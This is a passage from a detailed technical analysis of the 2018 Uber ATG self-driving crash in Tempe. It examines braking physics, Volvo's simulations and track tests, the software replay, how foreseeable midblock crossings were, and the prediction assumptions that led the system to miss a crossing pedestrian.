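Action suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. During that second the car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph because its route turned right at Curry Road, about 120 metres beyond the crash site. At 3.6 seconds before impact, the ADS had generated the plan to slow for this turn. The deceleration during suppression averaged about 1.2 m/s², roughly a sixth of ATG's braking limit. Most of the drop from 45 mph to the impact speed of 39 mph was therefore due to the approaching turn, not a response to Herzberg.

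When suppression ended, the car was about 3.5 metres from the point of impact. Braking within ATG's limits could not prevent the collision, so the ADS sounded the alert and initiated a plan to slow the car gradually. The operator had looked back at the road about a second before impact. She took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which disengaged the ADS, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

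A slight communication delay makes it unclear whether the gradual slowdown started before she took over, according to the NTSB's technical report. The logged speeds are also inconclusive. They fall by 1.5 mph in the last 0.18 seconds before she took the wheel, much more steeply than in the previous second, which could mean the slowdown had begun. But the drop is about twice what a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ would have allowed given how fast the car was already slowing, so a small error in the speeds or their timing could also explain it.

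By this stage, ATG's decision that the car should not brake just to make a crash less severe made little difference. If the car had braked at the full 7 m/s² from 0.2 seconds before impact, with no delay, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 37 mph. During action suppression, it had already covered most of the distance in which braking could have helped.

### What braking could have achieved

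A simplified calculation from the logged speeds shows roughly how much difference earlier braking could have made. It treats the point of impact as a fixed obstacle on a straight road and ignores any delay in the brakes.

The car was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. Averaging the speeds between rows gives 18.7 metres for the one second of action suppression and just under 3.6 metres for the remaining 0.2 seconds. The same method puts the car 76 metres away at 3.9 seconds, close to the NTSB's figure of 74, so the distances should be accurate to within a few per cent.

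The car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s). Stopping from that speed in 22.3 metres takes a constant deceleration of about 8.4 m/s². This is above ATG's limit of 7 m/s², so the log is consistent with the rule for declaring an emergency.

Suppose the ADS had applied its maximum braking at once. If v is the speed at the point of impact, then:

v² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3 ≈ 60

v ≈ 7.8 metres per second, or about 17 mph

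The jerk limit makes this result unattainable for ATG's software, because the braking has to build up. With a jerk of j, the deceleration after t seconds is jt until it reaches the braking limit. Until then:

speed lost = jt² / 2

distance covered = 19.3t − jt³ / 6

If braking had increased at 5 m/s³, the car would have covered the 22.3 metres in about 1.23 seconds, before braking reached its maximum. It would have slowed by 3.8 metres per second and hit her at about 35 mph. At 20 m/s³, the limit ATG adopted after the crash, braking would have reached its maximum in 0.35 seconds and the car would have hit her at about 23 mph.

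| Response from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed (mph) | Kinetic energy compared with the actual impact |
|---|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 | 100% |
| Braking to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | About 35 | About 79% |
| Braking to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 20 m/s³ | About 23 | About 36% |
| Braking at 7 m/s² at once | About 17 | About 20% |

By this calculation, removing action suppression alone would have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 mph. Raising the jerk limit as well would have reduced it much more, because the car had too little time left to brake gently.

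The results depend somewhat on the starting conditions. The car was already slowing slightly for the turn, and accounting for that lowers the 35 mph figure to about 30 and the 23 mph figure to about 22. If the emergency had begun at 1.3 seconds, the time given in the preliminary report, immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 14 mph. Braking would also have delayed the car's arrival, giving Herzberg time to walk further across its path.

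At the 0.92 g deceleration that Tempe police calculated, the Volvo needed just under 21 metres to stop from 43.2 mph. In theory, it could still have stopped in time if it had braked when action suppression began, but a brake delay of a tenth of a second would have used up the spare distance.

The NTSB gave an earlier deadline for an attentive driver, who would have had to brake as hard as possible by about two seconds before impact. It seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car takes to stop from the time remaining until the collision. This makes the deadline earlier than necessary, because a car braking to a stop travels only about half as far as it would in the same time at a steady speed.

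The ADS needed much more room, about 42 metres, to stop within its own limits. The car would travel 26 metres while the braking built up and another 16 metres at the full 7 m/s². It was 42 metres from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the collision. If the ADS had predicted correctly by then, it could have stopped in time without exceeding its limits.

ATG's emergency rules made this deadline abrupt. If the ADS had recognised the collision course 2.3 seconds before impact, it could have braked immediately and stopped before reaching her. At 2.1 seconds, unless it found a way to steer around her, it would have had to declare an emergency and delay braking for a second. By the end of that second, the car would have been about 20 metres away, too close to stop within the limits.

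When the deadline passed, 2.2 seconds before impact, the software had consistently classified Herzberg as a bicycle for about 0.4 seconds. She was roughly two-thirds of the way across the left lane, and the ADS was predicting that she would ride along it.

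## What simulations and track tests show about avoiding the collision

The deadline of 2.2 seconds before impact applied only to a car braking within ATG's limits. Volvo's safety systems and the operator could both have braked harder than those limits allowed, but the systems were off and the operator was looking down. After the crash, Volvo, ATG, the Tempe police and a British research centre each tested some of the ways events could have gone differently.

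### Volvo's simulation

Volvo modelled what a standard XC90 would have done in the test car's place with its factory systems active. According to the NTSB's final report, the company took the car's position and speed from the crash data. It then created 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on video from the forward-facing cameras. In every variation she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

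The simulated car identified the pedestrian as on a collision path at 50 metres, when she was fully within the radar's range and the camera's field of view. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and applied automatic emergency braking at 1.4 seconds. Volvo assumed the driver did nothing. The car missed her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

In the 17 successful cases, braking delayed the car long enough for the pedestrian to walk clear. At 1.7 metres per second, the speed implied by the crash log, a one-second delay would have let her cross most of the car's width. These results therefore depend on her continuing to walk. The video shows her looking over her right shoulder towards the car about a second before the collision. If she had seen it braking and stopped, she might have stayed in its path, and none of Volvo's variations covers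 that possibility.

Volvo chose the 20 variations to cover a range of possible movements, and the NTSB did not say how likely each one was, so avoiding the collision in 17 of them does not mean that the car had an 85 per cent chance of missing the pedestrian. The NTSB concluded only that the standard car "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

The assumption of perfect sensors probably matters more for the warning than for the braking. The test car's cameras recorded Herzberg only from about two seconds before impact, half a second after the simulated warning. Volvo's camera was different and may have performed better or worse at night. But even a system that recognised her only two seconds before impact would have had 0.6 seconds before the simulated AEB began.

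The simulation also left out any benefit from the operator responding to the warning. She had been looking down since six seconds before impact, and Volvo's warning would have come 2.3 seconds earlier than the ADS's alert. To stop short of Herzberg at the deceleration the Tempe police calculated, she would have had to be braking fully by about 1.1 seconds before impact. That would have left her only roughly 1.4 seconds to look up, understand the warning and brake, but even a late response could have lowered the impact speed.

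Volvo had an interest in the result, since the simulation concerned its own product. But an outside expert had reached a similar view more than a year before the NTSB's final report. Claims Journal (2018) reported that David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group backed by insurers, thought Volvo's system would have prevented or mitigated the crash. He was more guarded in an interview, saying only that it was possible Herzberg would have survived. He was giving an informed opinion about the system's general effectiveness and did not describe a test of this crash.

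### The system's limits at 45 mph

The simulated results are somewhat better than the limits Volvo's system was supposed to have. Besides the 43 mph ceiling for responding to pedestrians, the NTSB gave 28 mph as the most the system could take off the car's speed in doing so. (For a cyclist, the maximum reduction was 30 mph.)

According to the crash log, the car was travelling at about 43.6 mph when the simulated AEB began, slightly above the system's 43 mph ceiling. If that limit had been applied strictly, the AEB could not have begun until about 1.1 seconds before impact, by which time the ADS had slowed the car for its planned right turn. A person driving straight on at the speed limit would have stayed above 43 mph throughout.

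The limit on speed reduction is harder to reconcile with the simulation. Slowing by 28 mph from 43.6 mph would leave the car at 15.6 mph, and the 30 mph limit for cyclists would leave it at 13.6 mph. Yet Volvo reported impacts below 10 mph in the three variations where the car hit her. The NTSB did not explain the difference. The published limits may have been conservative, or Volvo's model may not have applied them.

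However, the 28 mph limit would not necessarily have changed the 17 successful cases. Suppose the car had braked at 0.92 g from 1.4 seconds before impact, when it was about 26 metres away, and held its speed after slowing by 28 mph. It would have covered 18 metres in about 1.4 seconds while braking, and the remaining 8 metres in another 1.1 seconds. It would have reached the point of impact about 1.1 seconds later than the real car did, and Herzberg would have walked another 1.9 metres by then. That is roughly the width of the car, so she might just have cleared it, although the bicycle also had to clear it. Any delay in the brakes would have reduced the margin.

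If she had stopped walking, the car under the same limit would have hit her at nearly 16 mph instead of the actual 39 mph, with about a sixth of the kinetic energy. The case that Volvo's system would have reduced the harm is therefore stronger than the case that it would have prevented the collision, because the reduction doesn't depend on where she would have been a second later.

### Tests with a real car

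Thatcham Research, the British motor insurers' research centre, ran a test that didn't assume perfect sensors. According to the NTSB, Thatcham replicated the crash on a closed course, using a standard 2017 XC90 travelling at the correct speed and a motorised dummy that crossed in front of it pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a significantly reduced speed.

The track tests support Volvo's simulation on two doubtful points. The real sensors could recognise a figure pushing a bicycle, and the system did respond at about the speed of the crash, despite the stated 43 mph limit. It is less clear how well the system responded, because the NTSB's final report does not give the number of runs, the proportion in which the car missed the dummy, or the impact speeds in the rest. The details are left to a separate item in the NTSB's public docket. The report also doesn't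 mention the lighting, which matters because a daytime test would show much less about the crash than one at night under street lights.

Thatcham Research calls itself an independent voice on car safety and advises insurers and manufacturers. Volvo Cars' press release *Volvo XC90 is a genuine life-saver* quotes Thatcham's director of research praising the car's "extraordinary safety record" in Britain. Thatcham's favourable opinion of the car is no reason to distrust its physical test, but the missing figures would let others judge the result.

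The NTSB also cited tests by the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars. Euro NCAP had last tested the XC90 as a 2015 model, before it had a test for pedestrian AEB. It added that test in 2016, according to Sari, Brookes and Avery in *AEB Performance in the UK; A Decade of Development*. The NTSB therefore used results for a 2017 Volvo S90, a saloon with the same generation of safety technology. At speeds of up to 60 km/h (37 mph), the S90 avoided hitting an adult crossing its path.

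A car needs nearly 50 percent more distance to stop at 45 mph than at 37 mph, so the S90 result can't simply be applied to the Tempe crash. The NTSB did not say whether the S90 failed at higher speeds or whether 37 mph was the fastest speed tested.

The pedestrian dummy also differed from Herzberg, mainly because she was walking beside a bicycle. Taylor (2024) based his tests on Euro NCAP's scenarios and had the dummy cross the car's path at right angles at the specified speed of 5 km/h (1.4 metres per second). He timed it so that, without braking, the dummy would be in line with the middle of the car when they met. Herzberg walked a little faster and also crossed at about a right angle, so the geometry is reasonably similar. However, Euro NCAP designed its pedestrian tests around the three most common urban scenarios, and the cyclist target described in its *AEB Cyclist* sits on a bicycle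 and moves its legs as if pedalling. Neither target exactly matches a person walking beside a bicycle. Thatcham's test is closer to the crash in this respect, although the Euro NCAP result comes with a definite speed.

### What an attentive driver could have seen

Four nights after the crash, the Tempe police tested how far away a driver could see a pedestrian on Mill Avenue. The test began at 10 p.m., in the same lighting as on the night of the crash. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothing, stood at several points along Herzberg's likely path with a bicycle at her left side. A second officer drove the crash car towards the site at 5 mph. The driver reported seeing her colleague, who was standing just off the median kerb, from 637 feet (194 metres) before the point of impact.

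The test is good evidence that the road was light enough to see a person. The NTSB's investigators attended and agreed that the street lights would have shown the pedestrian's path clearly enough. They also checked the sight lines from the height of the driver's seat and found nothing that would have blocked the operator's view in the 5.6 seconds before impact.

The test is much weaker evidence of when an ordinary driver would have noticed Herzberg. The officer knew that someone was standing there and was looking for her. At 5 mph, the officer also had about nine times as long to search each stretch of road as at 45 mph. According to the final report, the test did not reproduce the relative positions of the car and the pedestrian in the crash either. A distance of 194 metres would have given a driver at 45 mph almost ten seconds' notice, and the NTSB sensibly did not use that figure for its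 estimate.

It started instead from where drivers normally look. When the ADS first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was at the end of a curve and still under a road bridge. Eye-movement studies show that drivers on a curve do not usually scan outside their lane, so even an attentive driver might have missed her then. The car left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, as she stepped into the left through lane. She would then have been within the area drivers normally scan on a straight road.

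The NTSB calculated that, to avoid the collision, a driver would have had to start braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, or within 3.5 seconds of the ADS first detecting Herzberg. Rounded, these times give the Board's estimate of 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive operator to notice her and begin to respond.

The estimate is conservative because the NTSB set the braking deadline earlier than necessary. With the later deadline of about 1.1 seconds before impact, the driver would have had about 2.8 seconds after the curve, or 4.5 seconds after the first detection, to start braking. A driver who braked slightly after that deadline would have hit Herzberg much more slowly than the test car did.

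An attentive operator of a test car might have braked later than an attentive driver, though. A driver who sees someone walking towards the lane slows down because nobody else will. An operator has to wonder whether the software has detected the person too, and ATG wanted its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent. Any time spent waiting for the car to react would have come out of the 2 to 4 seconds. The car's gentle slowing for the right turn could have made this worse, since it might have briefly looked like a response to the pedestrian. The NTSB's estimate doesn't appear to allow for this hesitation, but even with a second's delay, an operator watching the road could probably have braked in time to avoid the crash or make it much less severe.

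### How ATG changed the software

ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018 with revised software. The revisions changed how the software predicted people's movements and how it handled emergencies. ATG had planned some of the changes before the crash, according to the NTSB's technical report, which does not identify them.

The software now kept every object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. It predicted possible paths from all of those positions and the goals associated with the current label. Those goals could now include crossing midblock, but only once the software had recognised the object as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

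If the revised software had still classified Herzberg as a bicycle, the midblock goal might not have helped. The software would have had to infer from her past positions that she was crossing. Those positions would have shown a steady walk across the road, but the old software had misjudged her direction even when it had a full second of them. Keeping the history would have given the new software better evidence, but the benefit would have depended on how much weight it gave that evidence relative to the goal of following the lane.

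ATG gradually removed the software's one-second delay before emergency braking, first shortening it and testing the effect. It also raised the jerk limit and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision it could no longer prevent. Volvo's warning and AEB systems now stayed on as a backup.

### Replaying the crash

NTSB investigators asked ATG what difference the changes would have made in Tempe, so ATG ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. ATG reported that this version would have detected Herzberg and correctly classified her as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It would also have predicted that she was crossing into the car's path, started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, and avoided her.

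If ATG's account of the replay is right, the sensors had collected enough data to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian by 4.5 seconds before impact, while the software in the car still classified her as "other". This would suggest that the ADS lacked a suitable way to represent the information it had, and that avoiding this crash did not require better sensors. Even the new software took until 1.1 seconds after the radar first detected her to identify her. The early readings may well have been too sparse for any software to classify reliably.

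The two NTSB documents describe the replay slightly differently. The technical report says that ATG used the sensor data from the crash, while the final report says that it simulated the circumstances, including the surroundings and Herzberg's known positions. Both descriptions may be accurate, but for different stages of the replay. Recorded data can show what new software would have perceived and predicted up to the moment it first acted differently from the old software. Once the simulated car brakes, it is no longer where the real car was, so the recording doesn't match what its sensors would pick up and the scene has to be modeled from then on.

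The early classification is therefore the part that depends most directly on the recording. If it is accepted, only a little modelling is needed to support the claim that the car would have avoided Herzberg. Four seconds before impact, the car was about 78 metres away. It could have stopped in that distance with ordinary braking, at a steady 2.6 m/s², which is little more than a third of ATG's limit.

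The replay provides almost no evidence about ATG's new emergency rules. The car braked so early and gently that the situation would never have become an emergency under the old limits either, and Volvo's AEB would have had no reason to act. Removing action suppression, raising the jerk limit and allowing the car to brake merely to reduce an impact would not have changed the result.

The correct label may also have made the changes to prediction less important. If the new software kept that label from 4.5 seconds onwards, it met the condition under which even the old rules could predict a midblock crossing, so they might have found the crossing path too, perhaps a little later. The biggest improvement in the replay could therefore be the classification. The NTSB's list of technical changes does not include a better classifier, but the technical report says that the September software contained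 "other changes" besides the ones it lists, and that ATG had altered how it combined information from the sensors.

ATG could have separated these effects by running the same data with one change at a time. For example, it could have kept the old classifier and changed only whether the software preserved the tracking history, or added only the midblock goal. Neither NTSB document reports any such runs. A replay that changed everything at once can show that the later software handled this recording, but not which change mattered.

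By September 2018, ATG's engineers had studied the crash for six months and would have had every reason to make sure that new software could handle it. That would be sound engineering, but it makes the recording a poor test of how the software would respond to other pedestrians. The NTSB did not say whether ATG had used the crash data to develop the new version, or whether it had tried variations of Herzberg's movement, as Volvo had.

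### Testing again at 25 mph

Software can avoid more pedestrians by braking more often, so a successful replay has to be weighed against the number of false alarms. ATG told the NTSB that false alarms, meaning hard braking for falsely detected emergencies, had not increased since it removed the action suppression delay, which it had originally added because of them.

That claim applied only to ATG's test conditions at the time, a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters where the cars drove at no more than 25 mph instead of 45. Stopping distances show how much easier the lower speed was for the software. The figures below assume that ATG left the maximum braking at 7 m/s² and ignore any delay before the brakes respond.

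| Software's braking limits | Stopping distance at 25 mph | Stopping distance at 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crash, with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | About 16 metres | About 42 metres |
| After the crash, with jerk limited to 20 m/s³ | About 11 metres | About 32 metres |

At 25 mph under the new limits, the car could wait until a pedestrian was about one second away and still stop in time. At 45 mph, it would have had to decide when the pedestrian was about 1.6 seconds away and three times as far, with fewer sensor readings and more time for a prediction to go wrong. Objects the software was unsure about would probably trigger false emergencies more often at that speed. The short loop was also much less varied than the five routes ATG had used around Tempe, so the lack of extra false alarms in Pittsburgh doesn't show that ATG could have safely removed the delay on Mill Avenue.

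The lower speed also made Volvo's AEB a more complete backup than it would have been in Tempe. A car travelling at 25 mph was well below the system's 43 mph limit for pedestrians. In theory, the system could also reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph, enough to stop it even if the pedestrian did not move clear.

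## How foreseeable the crossing was, from counts, interviews and fatality figures

The software may have lacked a goal for midblock crossing because ATG did not expect people to cross between intersections, or ATG may have known that they did and left the case out. Some of the evidence dates from after March 2018 and can show that people crossed midblock in Tempe, but only earlier evidence can show what ATG had reason to expect.

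### People on Mill Avenue

In June 2018, at the NTSB's request, the city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours along about 500 feet of the road, including the crash site. A nearby business held a musical event that day, so the usual number is probably smaller, perhaps much smaller. This stretch has no sidewalk, so people on foot had to walk on the median, beside the road or in it.

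The count does not separate people who crossed the road from people who walked along it. Even a few crossings would have mattered to a company that drove there as often as ATG, though. Suppose three people a day crossed the northbound lanes. At Herzberg's pace, crossing the 51 feet takes about nine seconds, so somebody would have been in those lanes for 27 of the day's 86,400 seconds. The NTSB reported that ATG's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. If those trips fell evenly across the day and night, then:

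trips that met someone crossing = 50,000 × 27 / 86,400 ≈ 16

The figure of 50,000 may be too high. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* says only that the Tempe operators had driven the loop "thousands of times". The operator in the crash had driven it 73 times. If all 254 operators had done the same, they would have made about 18,500 trips, with six such meetings. Either way, the stretch is less than 1 per cent of an 11.2-mile route, so the cars probably met many more people crossing elsewhere.

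The layout of the street also gave some reason to expect crossings at this spot. The median is about 71 feet wide there, and at the time it had an X-shaped pattern of red brick. Herzberg's family described the brickwork as "clearly designed to accommodate people to cross" in a $10 million notice of claim against the city, according to *NTSB: Self-driving Uber involved in deadly crash had software flaws*, by the local broadcaster ABC15. The family had a financial interest in saying so, but the NTSB also thought the brickwork looked like a pathway, and the city replaced it with rocks after the crash.

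Four signs on the median told people not to cross there and to use the crosswalk. Two stood on the median's eastern edge, about 30 feet north and 130 feet south of the crash site, and faced the northbound lanes. Someone stepping off the median, as Herzberg did, would have seen only the backs of those two. The city later made all four signs double-sided. The signs gave ATG reason to expect people to cross there, because a city has little reason to forbid a crossing that nobody attempts. ATG's cars passed them on every lap, and its maps included signs.

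Using a crosswalk was inconvenient because the nearest ones were 380 feet to the north and 2,700 feet to the south. Using the northern one to reach the point directly opposite would have added 760 feet, or more than two minutes at Herzberg's pace, and no established walkway led along the median to that crosswalk. Investigators could not determine how she had reached the median, so the distances give a general reason to expect midblock crossings there but don't explain hers.

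Casualties are a poor measure of how often people cross a road. The accident record lists no pedestrian deaths or injuries between the overpass and Curry Road in ten years, but that is statistically compatible with a true rate of almost one casualty every three years. At three crossings a day, there would have been about 11,000 safe crossings in that time. Some may have been safe because human drivers slowed down, which ATG's software would also have had to do.

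### What ATG's operators met and trained for

The operator in the crash and several colleagues told investigators that they had encountered people crossing midblock while the cars were driving themselves. How often this happened is less clear, because the NTSB's final report says "routinely" in its factual section and "occasionally" in its analysis. The interviews also took place after the crash, when everyone involved had been thinking about pedestrians.

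ATG could have had better figures than these. Operators could log events on the tablet and attended a debriefing with a supervisor after each shift, so reports of people crossing midblock could have reached the engineers in at least two ways. The final report does not give the number of such events operators logged or describe what the engineers did with them.

The training programme is firmer evidence, because it predates the crash. Trainees drove on a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians, and learned to scan for people crossing on and off crosswalks. The operator in the crash attended closed-course training in Pittsburgh in July 2017, eight months earlier. If her course followed the standard programme, ATG was preparing its staff for midblock crossings by then.

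The software also had a rule for predicting a midblock crossing from observed velocity, so someone at ATG had thought about the case. Given the rule and the training, midblock crossing was very unlikely to be new to the company.

ATG may still have had a defensible reason for leaving out the goal. A team building software in stages has to leave some known situations to the operator, and training operators to watch for pedestrians fits that approach. But the approach relies on the operator to cover a known gap, and the Board criticised ATG for managing that risk badly. The training staff may also have known things that the prediction engineers did not act on. The published evidence shows more clearly what the company as a whole knew than who decided to leave out the goal, or whether anyone explicitly decided to.

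### Deaths after dark and away from intersections

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a statement attached to the final report that a pedestrian death was "highly predictable". He noted that nearly 75 per cent of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in darkness and more than 70 per cent between intersections. He took these figures from an NTSB study published six months after the crash, so ATG could not have read it beforehand.

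The pattern was already present in earlier years, though. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026), a report for the association of state highway safety offices, lists the share of pedestrian deaths away from intersections for each year from 2015 to 2024. The share was 73.2 per cent in 2015 and 73.4 per cent in 2016, and it never fell below 72.9 per cent in that period.

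The latest federal figures are similar. According to *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, drivers killed 7,080 pedestrians in 2024, with 76 per cent of the deaths in the dark and 73 per cent away from intersections. Jackson and colleagues, using the same database, put the share away from intersections at 74.6 per cent, probably because NHTSA counts shoulders, medians and similar places separately. Arizona had 3.60 pedestrian deaths per 100,000 residents that year, the second-highest rate after New Mexico's, compared with 2.13 nationally.

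These figures describe deaths, so they can't show how common midblock crossing is. Suppose only one crossing in twenty is midblock, but each of those is 50 times as likely to be fatal. Midblock crossings would then account for about 72 per cent of deaths:

(0.05 × 50) / (0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.72

Data on how much people walk would help separate the two, but Jackson and colleagues point out that no good national data exist. Deaths away from intersections also include people who weren't crossing the road, such as those walking along it, stranded motorists and road workers.

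Deaths are arguably the more useful measure, however, for a developer deciding which movements to prepare for, because a rare movement that often kills people deserves more attention than a common one that seldom does. ATG had also chosen to test at night, when the deaths were concentrated. It set no limits on night testing, and five of its ten teams in Tempe worked shifts that ended at 10:30 p.m. or later.

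### What Arizona law required

Under one Arizona statute, pedestrians between adjacent intersections with working traffic signals may cross only in a marked crosswalk, and those crossing elsewhere outside a crosswalk must yield to vehicles. The NTSB concluded that Herzberg's crossing broke Arizona law but did not specify which of these rules it broke.

Where the first rule doesn't apply, pedestrians may legally cross outside crosswalks if they give way, as the second rule requires. Even a prediction model built on the assumption that every pedestrian obeys Arizona law would therefore have needed to represent midblock crossings.

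A separate statute requires drivers to "exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway", with no exception for pedestrians who are breaking the law. Seventeen days before the crash, the governor issued an executive order requiring companies testing automated vehicles with a person inside to follow the state's traffic code, which contains both statutes. A company can hardly meet this duty of care toward people crossing illegally if its software is not designed to account for them.

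Engineers can write legal rules into a behaviour model directly, for example by assigning a crossing goal only where the map shows a crosswalk. They can also introduce them by accident, by training the model mostly on recordings of people crossing where the law allows. The NTSB did not explain why ATG tied the goal to crosswalks. The reason may have had nothing to do with the law, since crosswalks are also an obvious place to expect people to cross.

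It is reasonable for a model to treat crossing as more likely at a crosswalk. Ruling it out elsewhere is a much stronger assumption, as a simple probability calculation shows:

odds of crossing after new evidence = earlier odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose a model gives a person beside the road a 5 per cent chance of crossing, or odds of 1 to 19. The person then steps towards the lane, which someone who is crossing is 20 times as likely to do as someone who isn't. The odds become 20 to 19, slightly better than even, and the car should slow down. If the model had started with a probability of zero because crossing there is illegal, no amount of evidence could raise it. ATG's rules were not quite this strict, since the software could still predict that someone would cross if it consistently labelled them a pedestrian.

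The law is useful for deciding who should give way, but it is poor evidence of what people will do. California and New York City have also both relaxed their jaywalking laws in recent years, so a model that based its predictions on the law would have needed new ones for the same streets.

### How rare the combination was

ATG could reply that midblock crossings were common but this one was unusual. Herzberg was walking a bicycle across a wide road at night and did not give way to the car. A developer can't prepare separately for every such combination.

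Several parts of the combination were common in fatal crashes nationally in 2024. The shares for lighting and location come from NHTSA, and those for road type and sidewalks from Jackson and colleagues.

| Feature of the Tempe crash | Share of US pedestrian deaths in 2024 with the same feature |
|---|---|
| In the dark | 76% |
| Away from an intersection | 73% |
| On an arterial road | 63% |
| No sidewalk | 62% |

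The NTSB did not give Mill Avenue's official road class, but its description fits an arterial, a road that carries through traffic and has ordinary intersections. If these four features were independent, they would occur together in about 22 per cent of deaths, or roughly 1,500 a year. They are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Herzberg also died at a typical hour for pedestrian deaths, at about 10 p.m. on a Sunday in March. NHTSA found that more pedestrians died between 9 p.m. and midnight than in any other three-hour period, both at weekends and in spring.

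Her failure to give way was also not unusual. The NTSB found methamphetamine in her blood at a level that strongly indicated impairment, and thought this might explain why she crossed in front of the car. Alcohol is a more common cause of impairment. According to NHTSA, in 27 per cent of fatal pedestrian crashes in 2024, a pedestrian who died had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 grams per decilitre, the legal limit for drivers in most states.

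It is harder to assess how foreseeable the bicycle was. NHTSA counts anyone on foot as a pedestrian, so its published figures do not show how many people were pushing a bicycle. In the Tempe count, 12 of the 78 people were cyclists. If the same share of the people in the earlier estimate had bicycles, ATG's cars would have encountered two or three of them on this stretch in 50,000 trips, and fewer at night. Many of them would probably have been riding. It is therefore quite possible that no ATG car had ever encountered a person pushing a bicycle across this part of Mill Avenue in the dark.

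That would be a fair explanation for the wrong label but a weaker one for the wrong path. A classifier may need many examples of an unusual shape to recognise it reliably, but software can predict the path of someone walking steadily without earlier examples of anyone like her.

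## Which assumptions excluded a crossing pedestrian

Herzberg walked in a nearly straight line at a steady pace, and ATG's software had her position for most of the last 5.6 seconds, but it never predicted that she would cross. The rules the NTSB documented largely explain why, because each is safe only if some condition holds for the road, the car or the operator. For instance, a rule that treats unknown objects as stationary is safe only where unknown objects do not move. "Assumption" here means such a condition, whether or not anyone at ATG believed it or wrote it down.

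| Assumption | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Every road user fits one class | The log gives Herzberg one label at a time, and no class covered a person on foot with a bicycle |
| Class and map position fix an object's goal | The ADS expected a "vehicle" or "bicycle" in a lane to follow the lane, and gave pedestrians no goal away from a crosswalk |
| An object that changes class is a new object | The ADS stopped using the tracking history at every change of label |
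| An object without a known goal stays where it is | The ADS treated "other" objects as static |
| Only an object whose predicted path meets the car's is a hazard | The car kept its speed while Herzberg's label alternated for more than a second |
| A detected emergency is often a false alarm | Action suppression held back braking for one second |
| An attentive operator will act | ATG made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency, but gave her no alert when suppression began |

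The final report lists the known classes as vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists. A bicyclist is someone riding, so the bicycle label assumed that the person was riding. Someone pushing a bicycle looks partly like a bicyclist but moves like a pedestrian, and the software had to assign the person to a single class.

The assumptions about false alarms and the operator depend on each other. Waiting a second does no harm if the alarm is false, and less harm if it is real and the operator brakes, but it is dangerous if the alarm is real and nobody is watching. On the crash trip, the operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, so there was about a one-in-three chance that she would be looking away if an emergency occurred at a random moment.

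ATG had some warning that operators broke its phone policy. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found from videos that 18 of them had done so, and it dismissed nine. It checked the videos infrequently, so the true number was probably higher. The NTSB also cited research showing that people are worse at noticing a system's failures when failures are rare. Relying on the operator to be attentive therefore becomes less safe as the software improves.

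### Prediction as a sum over goals

A short formula shows how the assumptions about road users interact. It is an idealisation, not ATG's code. The NTSB published no probabilities and said only that the ADS generated several possible paths from an object's goal and tracking history.

P(path | class, map, history) = Σ P(path | goal, history) × P(goal | class, map)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over every goal on the software's list. For example, an object labelled "bicycle" in the left lane might have a 90 per cent chance of following the lane and a 10 per cent chance of turning off. The software uses the object's recent positions to work out the likely paths for each goal, weights them by those chances and adds them up.

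If crossing is not on the list, P(goal | class, map) is zero for that goal, and the paths it would have produced drop out of the sum. The history can't bring them back, because it appears only in the other factor. A better design would let the history change the weights as well, using Bayes' rule (∝ means "is proportional to"):

P(goal | class, map, history) ∝ P(history | goal) × P(goal | class, map)

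The probability of a missing goal still stays at zero, but an unlikely goal can become likely. Suppose crossing starts with a probability of 1 per cent and following the lane with 99 per cent. A new position arrives every tenth of a second, and each sideways movement is three times as likely from someone crossing as from a cyclist drifting within the lane.

| Sideways steps in the history | Probability of crossing |
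|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 99.8% |

Now suppose the label changes after every two steps and the software discards the history each time. The probability climbs to 8 per cent, drops back to 1, and climbs to 8 again for as long as the object is in view. No goal is missing in this version. The software simply never has enough evidence at one time to expose its error. (Real lidar errors are not independent from one reading to the next, so the true climb would be slower than the table suggests.)

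One of ATG's rules doesn't quite fit the formula. The ADS assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from the person's observed velocity. This amounts to an extra goal, "carry on as before", which needs neither a crosswalk nor a lane. It would have been the most useful goal for an object whose class was in doubt, but ATG limited it to objects that the software had continually labelled as pedestrians. Objects labelled "other" did not get it, and nothing in the log shows that vehicles or bicycles did.

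### How "unknown" became "not moving"

In the log entry for 5.2 seconds before impact, the NTSB recorded that Herzberg's velocity "cannot be determined" and that the ADS predicted a static path. Predicting a static path from an unknown velocity is the closest thing in the case to a closed-world inference. Reiter's rule adds "not P" to a database whenever the database does not prove P. Here P is "this object is moving", and the software treated the lack of evidence for P as a reason to conclude that the object was static.

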